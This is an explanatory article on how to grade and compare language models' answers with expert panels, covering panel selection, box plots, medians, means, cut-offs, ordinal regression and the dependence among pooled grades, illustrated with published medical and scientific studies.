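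In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (June 2026), Cheng, He and colleagues returned to the same field but used a language model as the grader instead of experts. The model read highly cited papers and scored from 0 to 5 how strongly each paper supported each of nine explanations of superconductivity, guided by 25 examples from experts. The researchers used a sample of 50 papers to test whether the scores stayed stable when they reworded the prompt or changed the model. Stable scores can still be wrong, so this test does not replace a comparison with experts' grades.

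### A study of green chemistry

Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues (2025), in *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, used a larger panel on easier questions. Sixteen co-authors from seven countries graded five models' answers to ten questions about extracting useful compounds from agricultural waste. The reviewers were senior researchers, but many of the questions probably did not need such rare expertise. One, for example, asked what agricultural byproducts are and why they matter.

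The reviewers scored answers from 0 to 10, using one rubric that covered accuracy, depth, relevance and clarity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean score, 8.41, followed by Gemini with 7.73 and ChatGPT 4o with 7.60. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2 had the two lowest means, 7.36 and 7.15, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model got which.

All 16 reviewers graded all five models, and the researchers used the Friedman test, which compares the models' ranks within each set of matched scores. Unlike the Mann–Whitney test, it accounts for the same reviewers having graded every model. Claude scored significantly higher than every model except Gemini (p = 0.38). These rankings are more informative than the scores because each score combines four qualities.

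The reviewers did not know which model had written which answers, but they received the answers as five "exams", each containing one model's answers to all ten questions. A strong first answer could therefore have raised a reviewer's opinion of the next nine. The researchers randomized the order of the exams, but apparently only once, so every reviewer may have read the same model last. Shuffling the answers separately for each question and reviewer would have avoided both problems.

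Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues chose not to hold a practice session because they wanted the scores to reflect the natural variety of scientific opinion. A panel's scores should show where experts disagree about the science, but scores also vary when one reviewer reads "depth" as detail and another reads it as insight. Without practice grading, nobody can tell these two sources of variation apart. A session that settled only the meaning of the rubric would have left the reviewers free to disagree about the chemistry.

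The researchers argue that having co-authors as reviewers created no conflict of interest, since the reviewers worked blind and did not discuss their scores. This defends the ranking well, but the overall level of the scores less well, because the reviewers knew they were grading AI and their attitudes to it varied. Before grading, three of the 16 reviewers rated the trustworthiness of AI tools at 4 or 5 out of 5, and afterwards ten did. The answers may have earned this trust, but growing trust could also have made reviewers more generous as they went along. The researchers recommend repeating the study with blinded graders from outside the team.

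### How the choice of panel can change a conclusion

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest example of a result that depends on the panel. They asked whether model judges could replace experts in grading recipes for new materials. Two language models proposed 20 recipes, and eight volunteers from three institutions scored each one from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, taking about 23 minutes per recipe. The researchers then measured how closely each model judge's overall scores followed the experts' scores, once for the whole panel and once for the three graders from the institution whose members had reported the most confidence.

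| Model judge | Correlation with the three most confident graders | Correlation with all eight graders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August version | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, November version | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The August version of GPT-4o best matched the three confident graders, and the researchers chose it to grade the models in the rest of their study. The November version best matched the full panel of eight, so they might have chosen it instead if they had gone by all the graders.

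Confident graders may know the subject better, which is a reason to trust the smaller panel. They also agreed much more about whether a recipe was feasible, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70, compared with −0.58 for all eight graders. The negative value means that the full panel's grades did not consistently separate feasible recipes from infeasible ones.

But confidence is weak evidence of expertise. The three confident graders, all master's students, had an average confidence of 4.47, while the group that included two doctoral candidates was the least confident, with an average of 1.90. The recipes may have been closer to the students' specialities, or the doctoral candidates may have been more aware of what could go wrong. The three students also came from one institution, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same habits. The smaller panel also agreed less than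 the full panel about whether the raw materials were suitable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.80.

With only 20 recipes, chance could also explain much of the change in the correlations. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0.23 to 0.83, which includes every figure in the table, so we cannot tell from this study which version of GPT-4o is the better judge. A larger set of recipes would narrow the intervals. An exam set could have shown which graders noticed real errors, without relying on how confident they felt.

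## How should medians, means and box plots of grades be read?

Most papers report only a few summaries of the grades, usually including a median or a mean and often a box plot. Such summaries suit measurements like blood pressure, which can take many different values. A grade on a five-point scale has only five possible values, so many grades are equal, and a summary can hide a large difference between two models or exaggerate a small one.

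### The parts of a box plot

The mean is the sum of the grades divided by the number of grades. Every grade affects it, so a single 1 among nineteen 5s lowers it to 4.8. The median is the middle grade when the grades are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle grades if there is an even number of grades. In the same example, the median is still 5.

Quartiles divide the ordered grades into four groups of equal size. The middle half of the grades lies between the lower and upper quartiles, and the distance between these two quartiles is the interquartile range (IQR). Papers often give the two quartiles in brackets after the median, as in "4 (3–5)", and call them the IQR.

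In a box plot, the box runs from the lower quartile to the upper quartile, with a line at the median. Lines called whiskers extend from the box, and Krzywinski and Altman (2014) describe two conventions for them in *Visualizing samples with box plots*. Some whiskers run to the lowest and highest values. Others stop at the furthest value within 1.5 IQRs of the box, and any value beyond that is called an outlier and appears as a separate dot. If the data follow a bell curve, whiskers of this second kind cover about 99.3% of values, so outliers are rare.

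If most grades are the same, both quartiles can fall on that grade, and the box in a box plot shrinks to a line. The IQR is then 0, and because the whiskers extend at most 1.5 times the IQR, they disappear. The plot then marks every other grade as an outlier, even if it is only one point away. The manual for the plotting software ggplot2, *geom boxplot*, describes the chart as a display of a continuous variable, which a five-point grade is not. The statistician Nick Cox, in a comment recorded in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Interpreting box plots with categorical variables* (2023), calls box plots "of limited use" for a variable with whole-number values from 0 to 5.

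In published studies, the boxes in box plots of grades often collapse to lines. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation* (2026), two ophthalmologists graded exam questions that five models had written. All five models had a median and both quartiles of 5 for content rigor, so their boxes would be identical lines.

Models with the same median can have different grades. *Large language models and child mortality* (2026) gives a median accuracy of 4 for each of four models, but their grades differed significantly (p = 0.005). The upper quartile was 5 for ChatGPT and Gemini but 4 for Claude and Bing AI, so the first two received more 5s.

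### Two models with the same median and mean

Suppose the hospital pharmacist asks models A and B 20 questions each, and one pharmacologist grades the answers on the protein scale, where 4 means the answer has only minor errors and 1 means it is entirely wrong.

| Model | Graded 1 | Graded 2 | Graded 3 | Graded 4 | Graded 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 4.55 |
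| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 5 | 4.55 |

Both sets of grades add up to 91, which gives a mean of 4.55. When each set is sorted, the tenth and eleventh grades are 5s, so the median is 5. A paper that reported only the mean and median would make the models look identical.

A box plot would make the grades of models A and B look different, but misleadingly. The lower quartile lies between the fifth and sixth lowest grades. For model A these are both 4s, so its box runs from 4 to 5, with the median line on the upper edge. For model B they are both 5s, and the upper quartile is also 5, so the box collapses to a line at the top of the scale. Model B's 4 and two 1s appear as outliers, and the two 1s may look like a single dot because they sit at the same height.

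Model B got two of its 20 answers entirely wrong, while model A never did worse than a minor error. Yet at a glance model B seems the more consistent of the two, because its wrong answers appear only as a couple of outliers. These outliers matter because they are the answers that could hurt a patient, whereas in many fields an outlier is likely to be an instrument error and can safely be given little attention. ggplot2 has a setting that hides outliers, and with it model B would look perfect.

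The standard deviation, which measures how far grades typically lie from their mean, is 0.51 for model A and 1.23 for model B. The pharmacist could have taken this difference as a warning, but could not have learned from it how many answers were wrong, or how badly.

A stacked bar chart would show the share of answers at each grade. Each model gets a bar of the same length, divided into coloured segments in proportion to the number of answers at each grade. Model A's bar would be 45% 4s and 55% 5s, while Model B's would be 85% 5s, 5% 4s and 10% 1s. *ConsumerCheck* (2022), a paper on software for analysing taste tests, shows people's ratings of ham first as box plots and then as stacked bars. The stacked bars show that 14 consumers, or 17%, gave one product the lowest possible rating.

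*Plotting Likert and Other Rating Scales*, by Robbins and Heiberger, recommends stacked bars that diverge from a central line, with favourable ratings on the right and unfavourable ratings on the left. This makes the totals on each side easy to compare. The line is centred on the neutral category, which works for attitudes. An accuracy scale has no neutral point, so the researcher has to decide, and should report, which grades count as favourable.

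### Why a median can be 3.7

Graders usually give whole numbers, but many published medians are fractions. A median ending in .5 may come from an even number of grades. In the study of bone stress injuries, *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, five experts graded ten answers from each model, for 50 grades per model. ChatGPT's median for comprehensiveness was 4.5. If this is the median of all 50 grades, exactly half of them were 5s.

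A median of 3.7 is possible on a whole-number scale when several graders' scores for each answer are averaged first. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning vs. conventional large language models for BI-RADS educational questions answering*, tested eight models in English and Chinese on 49 questions about BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast scans. Three radiologists graded each answer, and the researchers averaged the three grades before calculating the median. An average of three whole numbers can end in a third or two-thirds, and the best model, ChatGPT-o1, had a median of 3.7, which is 11 divided by 3, rounded.

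Four different sets of grades add up to 11:

- 4, 4 and 3
- 5, 3 and 3
- 5, 4 and 2
- 5, 5 and 1

In the first set, the radiologists nearly agreed that the answer was roughly correct. In the last, two thought the answer correct and unusually insightful, while the third thought it irrelevant, incoherent or missing. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the average grade alone.

Averaging the grades also affects how many answers are counted as erroneous. A grade of 2 meant that an answer was factually incorrect, and Tang and colleagues counted an answer as erroneous if its average was 2 or less. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 3 averages 2.33, so it would not be counted, although two of the three radiologists judged it factually incorrect. Even with this lenient rule, ChatGPT-o1 made errors in 11 of its 49 English answers and 6 of its 49 Chinese ones. Neither count can be inferred from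 the median of 3.7.

Li and colleagues, who tested answers about visual field defects, averaged an answer's three grades only if they were within one point of each other. Otherwise the graders discussed the answer and agreed on a score. This rule makes the averages easier to interpret, because an average of 3.67, for example, can come only from grades of 4, 4 and 3.

Averaging can also make a box plot look like evidence that graders agree. Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou (2026), in *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, had ten rheumatologists grade four models' answers to 54 questions about pregnancy and rheumatic disease. Each data point in their box plots is the average of the ten grades for one answer. DeepSeek's averages for accuracy ranged only from 3.8 to 4.7, with an IQR of 0.3. Vossen and colleagues take such narrow spreads to suggest "strong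 agreement among raters".

A narrow box in a plot of the answers' average grades shows that those averages were similar, but it cannot show that the graders agreed. Suppose five of the ten rheumatologists had given every answer a 5 and the other five had given every answer a 3. Every average would be exactly 4, and the box would shrink to a line, although the two halves of the panel disagreed about every answer. The study's measure of agreement for DeepSeek's accuracy was −0.043, where 0 means no better than chance.

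The spread in a box plot therefore depends on what each point stands for:

| Each point is | The box shows | The box hides |
|---|---|---|
| One grade, with all graders and answers pooled | Differences between answers and between graders, mixed together | Which of the two caused the spread |
| One answer, averaged over its graders | Differences between answers | Disagreement between graders |
| One grader, averaged over all the answers | Differences in severity between graders | Good and bad answers |
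| One grader's grade for a single answer | Disagreement about that answer | How the model did on other questions |

### Three summaries of the same hip-surgery grades

Davis, Guevel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models in patient education*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini on ten questions that patients ask about an operation to reposition the hip socket. Three surgeons graded each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The paper's results section gives three summaries:

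| Summary | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| Share graded 4 or more | 86.7% | 30% |

The medians and means suggest that ChatGPT was better by about one point, while the percentages make it look almost three times as good. All three are calculated from the same grades. Readers can recover those grades because the paper gives the median and range for each answer, which with three graders are the middle, lowest and highest grades.

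| Grade | ChatGPT: number of grades | ChatGPT: share at this grade or higher | Gemini: number of grades | Gemini: share at this grade or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 43% | 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 13 | 87% | 6 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 90% | 15 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 97% | 4 | 93% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2 | 100% |

These counts reproduce the published medians and percentages. They give means of 4.17 and 3.13, which match the paper's abstract. The results section gives 4.07 and 3.23 instead, so those figures are probably mistakes.

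The counts also explain the large gap between the percentages. Half of Gemini's grades were 3s, just below the cut-off of 4. A 3 meant a "generally accurate" answer with some omissions or minor factual errors. If that is good enough for the purpose, the cut-off drops to 3 and Gemini looks only slightly worse, at 80% against 90%. With a cut-off of 5, Gemini has 10% against 43%.

A one-point difference between two medians may reflect only a few grades. If three of ChatGPT's 4s had been 5s, its median would have risen from 4 to 5, but its mean would have risen by only 0.1. The difference in this study reflects more than a few grades, because the two sets of counts differ all the way up the scale.

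The paper describes the 86.7% as a share of responses, but it is a share of grades (26 of 30). Each model gave only ten responses, so a share of responses would have to be a multiple of 10%. Of each model's ten answers, seven of ChatGPT's and none of Gemini's got at least a 4 from all three surgeons. Nine of ChatGPT's and two of Gemini's got at least a 4 from two or more surgeons.

None of these totals shows where ChatGPT failed. The surgeons gave its worst answer, about alternatives to the operation, grades of 1, 2 and 4. The alternatives it suggested included injections of platelet-rich plasma, which have shown a benefit only in animal studies, according to Davis and colleagues. A patient deciding whether to have surgery might care more about this answer than about the other nine.

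### From a mean of 4.6 to "88% accurate"

Percentages like these are popular because they are easier to understand than a mean grade. In *Evaluating the accuracy and relevance of ChatGPT responses to frequently asked questions*, Zhang, Liau and colleagues (2024) put 50 questions about knee replacement to ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have long since replaced. Two surgeons graded the answers, and a third decided the grade if their grades differed by two points or more. The mean accuracy grade was 4.6. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if its average or final grade was at least 4, and reported that 88% were accurate.

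| Average or final grade | Number of answers | Share at this grade or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 60% |
| 4.5 | 12 | 84% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 100% |

The same grades would have supported the claim that ChatGPT was accurate 60% of the time with a cut-off at 5, or 96% of the time with a cut-off at 3.5. The scale's labels do not determine which cut-off is right. A 5 meant "very accurate", a 4 "accurate" and a 3 "somewhat accurate", so readers could set the minimum anywhere from 3 to 5, depending on how strict they are.

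Under the study's cutoff, all four answers that scored 3.5 count as inaccurate, even though one surgeon rated each of them accurate and the other rated it somewhat accurate. The two surgeons must have given each answer a 4 and a 3, because an answer with a larger gap would have gone to the third surgeon.

The paper's discussion also says that all assessors rated the 44 accurate answers "accurate" or "very accurate". That cannot be true of an answer about types of anaesthesia. Its grade of 4 came from the third surgeon, after the first two had differed by at least two points, so one of them must have given it a 3 or less.

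The choice of cut-off can even reverse a ranking. In the pharmacist's comparison, model A beats model B by 100% to 90% if a 4 counts as accurate, but loses by 55% to 85% if only a 5 counts. Researchers who chose the cut-off after seeing the grades could therefore pick the winner. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by setting their cut-off in advance.

The best cut-off depends on how the answers will be used. A doctor editing a draft leaflet can probably correct the minor errors in an answer graded 4, but patients reading alone may not notice them. For patients, the lowest grades matter most. The lowest in this study, 2.5, went to an answer about how much weight to put on the leg after the operation, and readers could not tell this from the mean of 4.6 or the 88%.

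### When the grades have two peaks

A mean or median describes the centre of the grades, which is most useful when the grades cluster around it. *Assessing ChatGPT vs. evidence-based online responses for polycystic ovary syndrome self-management* (Graca, Dallaway and colleagues, 2026) had enough graders to show that grades sometimes do not cluster this way. In the study, 43 health professionals from 14 countries graded answers about polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder, on a scale from 0 ("harmful") to 4 ("excellent"). A grade of 1 meant "inaccurate", and both 2 and 3 meant accurate but in need of some clarification. All 43 graded the same texts, so the spread of grades for an answer comes entirely from differences between graders.

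The researchers reported distributions with two peaks for three of the 12 questions, including one on whether a patient needs to lose weight. The peaks appeared particularly in the grades for ChatGPT, which had a published median of 3 and quartiles of 3 and 4 on all three questions. ChatGPT had the same median and quartiles on two other questions, for which the researchers reported no second peak.

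An invented example shows how this can happen. Both of these panels have 43 graders:

| Grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with one peak | 0 | 1 | 8 | 22 | 12 |
| Panel with two peaks | 0 | 9 | 1 | 12 | 21 |

Each panel has a median of 3, quartiles of 3 and 4, and a mean of 3.05. In the first panel, a 3 fairly describes the general view. In the second, nearly half the graders think the answer excellent and a fifth think it inaccurate. Reporting a 3 for that panel would hide the most important finding, that the experts are divided.

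The next step would be to find out why. Graca and colleagues' panel included gynaecologists, dietitians and acupuncturists, who may have different views on weight loss. Or the graders may have agreed about the medicine but differed over how much clarification a patient needs. Separate counts for each profession and the graders' comments could help distinguish these explanations.

The two peaks may also not mean that the graders disagreed much. The researchers plotted the grades as smoothed curves, which run through values that nobody could give, such as 3.5. If about half the graders give a 3 and half give a 4, a lightly smoothed curve can have two peaks even though the graders almost agree. Peaks at 1 and 4 would show much more disagreement. A plain count of each grade would avoid any confusion.

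### What a report should print

The most useful figures to report are the counts of each grade for each model. Readers can use them to calculate the pooled median, mean and quartiles, and the share of grades above any cut-off. The counts can't be recovered from any one of those summaries. A five-point scale requires only five counts per model.

Soong, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Improving accuracy of GPT-3/4 results on biomedical data*, plotted counts of each grade beside the averages. Their graders used a three-point scale for answers to 19 questions about a type of lymphoma. GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Prometheus had similar average accuracy, 1.82 and 1.74, but the averages don't show that Prometheus had both more very bad grades and more very good answers. Of its 57 grades, 29 were 1s, the lowest grade, which was more than any other model received. It also averaged above 2.5 on four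 questions, compared with two for GPT-3.5.

Summaries can still help readers make quick comparisons. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (2026), in which the graders were patients, shows every rating in stacked bars and adds a table of means, medians, IQRs and ranges. ChatGPT's answers to the first two questions had the same mean satisfaction, 5.6 out of 7, but medians of 7 and 6. Low grades should be reported separately when they could mean harm. Li and colleagues, for example, report how many of each model's answers had final safety scores of 3 or less, and how many had 2 or less.

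A report should also state the number of questions, graders and grades separately. "n = 60" could mean 60 answers with one grader each or 20 answers with three graders each, and the second design tests the model on far fewer questions. Krzywinski and Altman found that fewer than 20% of the box-plot figures in one journal's 2013 papers gave both the sample size and the type of whisker. They advise against box plots for fewer than five values, so three pharmacologists' grades for one answer should appear as three separate points. *Visualizing health inequality data* (2025) recommends that side-by-side box plots each contain the same number of points, unless the chart shows how the numbers differ.

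The caption should specify what each point or segment stands for, and whether anyone averaged or discussed the grades before plotting them. If the hospital's three pharmacologists each graded all 20 answers from each model, the caption for the pharmacist's stacked bar chart could be "20 answers per model, three graders, 60 individual grades per bar, before discussion."

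## Can the grades be averaged, and how should models be compared?

The usual way to compare two models is to compare their average grades. This assumes that the steps between grades are equal, but an ordinal scale records only the order of the grades. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers on computer-generated text made this assumption and only one justified it. They also argue that averages can rank two models in the wrong order even when the steps are equal.

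### How rounding can reverse a ranking

The quality of an answer can vary continuously, but a grader has to choose a whole number. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suppose that the grader rounds up, so that an answer with a hidden quality of 3.2 gets a 4 and one with 4.1 gets a 5. Two invented models, X and Y, show what can go wrong:

| Model | Hidden quality of its answers | Average quality | Grades | Average grade |
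|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | All 3.95 | 3.95 | All 4 | 4.0 |
| Y | Half 3.05, half 4.05 | 3.55 | Half 4, half 5 | 4.5 |

X is better than Y by 0.4 points but scores 0.5 points lower, because rounding up adds 0.05 to each of X's answers and 0.95 to each of Y's. Rounding to the nearest whole number can cause the same reversal, for example if every quality in the table were half a point lower. No statistical method can recover the right order from these grades alone, because the grader's rounding removed the information needed to do so.

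Rounding up adds less than one point, so it can reverse a ranking only when two models' averages are less than one point apart. In the hip-surgery study by Davis and colleagues, ChatGPT's average was 1.03 points above Gemini's, just too much for rounding alone to explain. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that small differences are common, because many new models are only slightly better than the ones they replace.

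The example also depends on a coincidence, that all of X's answers fall just below a boundary between grades and all of Y's fall just above one. Real answers are more spread out, and graders' impressions vary. If those impressions varied around the true quality with a standard deviation of half a point, X would average about 4.4 and Y about 4.0, which is the right order. Some disagreement between graders can therefore make an average more trustworthy.

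Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the usual method, averaging grades, on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model. They recruited 90 online workers to read the stories. Based on earlier research, they expected readers to prefer each size of GPT-3 to the next smaller one, to prefer human writers to the smallest, and to like human writers and the largest equally. Average grades on a five-point scale matched two of these five expectations. The researchers also tested an alternative, in which readers read five stories from each writer and then estimated the chance that one writer was better than another. These estimates matched all five expectations.

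This supports asking readers to compare writers directly more than it counts against averaging. Readers answered different questions under the two methods, so rounding may have had little to do with the result. The average grades also put all four sizes of GPT-3 in the expected order, but two of the gaps were not statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say their sample was large enough that their tests were almost certain to detect gaps of the observed size. That can't be right for these two gaps, because a test with that much power would have found them significant.

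### Unequal steps and the defence of averages

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) examined articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the grades as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can produce false alarms, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several items does not solve the problem, because any distortion shared by all the items remains.

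Averaging grades can reverse the order of two models when the quality of one varies more than that of the other. Suppose a model's answers range from terrible to superb. The terrible ones get a 1, but the superb ones can't get more than a 5, so the average grade understates the model's average quality. A steadier model that is worse on average could then get a higher average grade. *Ordinal Models*, a teaching page on these methods, gives an example from film ratings. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, put one film 0.14 standard deviations above another, while a method designed for ordinal data put it 0.20 below. Both differences were statistically significant. *Ordinal Models* acknowledges that this example was picked deliberately and says that nobody knows how often such reversals happen in practice.

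The upper limit of the scale may matter less for accuracy than for film ratings. A film can be better than it needs to be to get five stars, but an answer with no mistakes can't become more accurate. If a 5 means "completely correct", a researcher may want an average that gives no credit beyond it.

The article *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* cites a review by Geoff Norman, an expert on research methods in medical education, to defend averages. Norman used real and simulated data to argue that tests based on means, such as the t-test, work well with ordinal data and are generally more robust than tests based on ranks. The article notes that other experts accept such tests only if each group has at least five to ten observations and the data roughly follow a bell curve. Grades from an easy set of questions would fail the second condition because nearly all of them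 would be 5s.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A t-test can rarely find a difference between mean grades when there is none, but it may still mislead if the mean grades don't reflect the models' quality. Norman's evidence is mostly about how often the test finds false differences, while reversals are an example of mean grades not reflecting quality.

### When the choice of numbers matters

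One way to check whether averaging is safe is to compare the share of each model's answers graded at or above every cut-off. In the hip-surgery study, ChatGPT had the larger share at each one, a pattern statisticians call stochastic dominance. ChatGPT would therefore have the higher average however far apart the grades were, as long as they stayed in order. The spacing would affect only the size of the gap between the averages.

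The hospital pharmacist's two models are harder to compare. Model A got nine 4s and eleven 5s, while model B got seventeen 5s, one 4 and two 1s. B has more 5s, but A has more grades of at least 4. Their averages are equal only because the usual numbers make the step from 1 to 4 three times as large as the step from 4 to 5. If the gap between an entirely wrong answer and a 4 matters more than that, A is better. For drug safety it probably does, but the pharmacist has to decide this because it can't be settled by a test.

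Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for dominance before comparing averages or ranks. They invent a survey in which 40% of Marines and 5% of students are never sad, while 30% of Marines and 20% of students are always sad. Tests of means and of ranks would both suggest that students are sadder, although more Marines are always sad. They also provide a method for judging whether a pattern like this is likely to hold beyond the sample, because small samples can show or hide it by chance.

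Dominance protects only against unequal steps. In the rounding example, Y's grades dominate X's even though X is better.

### Ordinal regression, step by step

Ordinal regression estimates how much better one language model is than another without treating the steps between grades as equal. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain the method in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*. Its most common form uses the statistical model that Ferrando and colleagues describe, in which four thresholds, or cut-points, divide a hidden quality into five grades. The grade depends on where the grader's impression of that quality falls relative to the cut-points. The software estimates the cut-points from the grades, so they don't have to be evenly spaced.

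The impression depends on the model, the question and the grader, plus some leftover variation. The leftover part covers everything else, such as a lucky phrase or a tired grader. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the formula is:

**P(grade ≤ c) = Φ(cut-point c − quality)**

**quality = model + question − grader severity**

P(grade ≤ c) is the chance that the grade is c or lower, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Grader severity is a grader's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than colleagues.

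Suppose the pharmacist's software puts the cut-points at −2, −1.5, −1 and 0. Model A is the baseline, so its model term is 0, and model B has a coefficient of 0.5. On an average question with an average grader, A's quality is 0. Its chance of a 4 or lower is Φ(0), or 50%, which leaves a 50% chance of a 5. B's chance of a 4 or lower is Φ(0 − 0.5), or 31%, which leaves 69%. The other grades follow in the same way:

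| Grade | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 69% |
| 4 | 34% | 24% |
| 3 | 9% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 1% |

The coefficient of 0.5 means that, when the same grader grades the same question, B's answers are better by half a standard deviation of the leftover variation, not by half a grade. In this example, B's average grade is about a third of a point higher. On a much easier question, with a question term of 1.5, 93% of A's answers and 98% of B's would get a 5. The coefficient would be the same, but the averages would differ by only 0.05 because both models would be near the top of the scale.

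Suppose a strict grader, with a severity of 0.5, grades model B. The severity cancels out B's advantage, so B gets the same grades as A would from an average grader. If the strict grader had graded only B and everyone else only A, the regression could not separate severity from quality. Separating them requires graders who have graded both models, or at least some overlap that links the two models.

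Graders can also differ in how they space their grades. One might rarely give a 5 but also rarely give a 1, which a single number for severity can't describe. *VetScore* (2026), a study of how harmful false claims in veterinary answers might be, therefore estimates separate cut-points between grades for each grader, and these differed substantially. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a related method for summaries graded on several qualities. It estimates each grader's severity and how hard it is to score well on each quality. *Skewed Score* (2025) applies similar regressions to model judges, with extra terms for biases such as a preference for longer answers.

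Ordinal regression can also detect smaller differences. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) simulated experiments in which one system was better. They compared ordinal regression with a linear regression that had the same terms for graders and texts but treated the grades as ordinary numbers. With 50 texts, the ordinal method found the difference about as often as the linear one did with 100, which would save an expert panel a lot of reading. Its advantage was largest when the difference was small and the grades varied a lot.

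The saving in a real study may be smaller, because Howcroft and Rieser generated their artificial grades with an ordinal regression, so the ordinal method's assumptions were sure to hold. They also acknowledge that a simpler test, such as comparing the share of favourable grades, can be enough if the difference is large.

Researchers can report averages, which are easier to understand, and use ordinal regression as a check. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) did this for experts' grades of simulated counselling sessions with AI counsellors. The counsellors differed in the same direction in both analyses. Bürkner and Vuorre argue that researchers often need an ordinal regression to find out whether averages are good enough, so they might as well report its results.

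### What rank tests can do

Tests based on ranks are an older alternative. They are easier to run than ordinal regression and need no estimate of the cut-points.

| Method | What it compares | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney, also called Wilcoxon rank-sum | Two models' grades, ranked together | Ignores which grades come from the same grader or question |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Pairs of grades for two models, ranked by the size of the difference | Needs differences to be comparable, such as 5 to 3 and 2 to 1 |
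| Friedman | Three or more models, ranked within each matched set of grades | Does not show how much better one model is |
| Ordinal regression | The models' hidden quality, allowing for questions and graders | Needs more data and more assumptions |

When one pharmacologist grades both models' answers to the same question, the grades are paired, so the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is suitable rather than the rank-sum test, which is for independent grades. However, the signed-rank test ranks a drop from 5 to 3 above a drop from 2 to 1, which makes sense only if two steps near the top of the scale are larger than one near the bottom. That may not be true if the steps are very uneven. The Friedman test avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the grades within each matched set.

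Rank tests are reasonable for simple comparisons, such as two models with one grade per question. They are less useful when a study has several graders, several questions and perhaps two languages, because they can't easily separate the effects of each. Five-point scales also produce many ties. If both models get a 5 on most questions, only the remaining questions help to tell them apart.

### Why 160 grades are not 160 independent observations

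In the green-chemistry study by Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues, 16 reviewers graded each model's answers to ten questions, which makes 160 grades per model. These grades are not independent, although many statistical tests would treat them as if they were. If a model makes a serious mistake in one answer, all 16 reviewers may give that answer a low grade because of the same mistake. Similarly, a reviewer who dislikes long answers may mark a model down ten times for the same reason.

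A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20% of the variance in one model's grades comes from differences between graders, 30% from differences between questions, and the remaining 50% is independent from grade to grade. With a total variance of 1, the variance of the model's average is:

**0.2/16 + 0.3/10 + 0.5/160 = 0.046**

The first part shrinks only with more graders and the second only with more questions. An average of 160 independent grades would have a variance of 1/160, or about 0.006. The actual variance is what 22 independent grades would give. With only ten questions, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to at most 33 independent grades.

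A crossed design, in which the same graders score two models' answers to the same questions, removes some of the uncertainty from the comparison because grader severity and question difficulty largely cancel out. A grader's preference for one model's style can still bias the comparison, as can a question that happens to suit one model.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured the resulting risk of finding a false difference between systems. They had 60 online workers grade summaries on seven-point scales, and used ordinal regression to estimate how much the workers differed in severity and in which systems they preferred. They then simulated studies comparing equally good systems, with 100 documents per study and three grades per summary. When the same three graders did all the grading, the t-test found a false difference in about 40% of studies, rather than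 the 5% expected at the usual significance level.

A test that makes no assumption about the shape of the data did no better, so switching from means to ranks would not solve the problem. Even with 60 graders, the false-alarm rate was about 8%. Trained experts probably disagree less than online workers, which would reduce the problem. But expert panels often have five or fewer members, and small panels had the highest false-alarm rates.

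One of the two solutions Steen and Markert suggest is a regression with terms for graders and documents, including terms for each grader's preferences between systems. The regression need not be ordinal. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) treats grades from 1 to 5 as roughly continuous but includes terms for each case and grader. These terms account for strict graders and difficult cases, but not for a grader who prefers one source's style.

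The other solution is to average grades until the results are independent. With only three pharmacologists, the pharmacist could average their grades for each answer and then compare the models across the 20 questions, using 20 pairs of averages instead of 60 pairs of grades. The conclusion would apply to other questions of the same kind graded by these three people, but three graders are too few to show how pharmacologists in general would judge the models.

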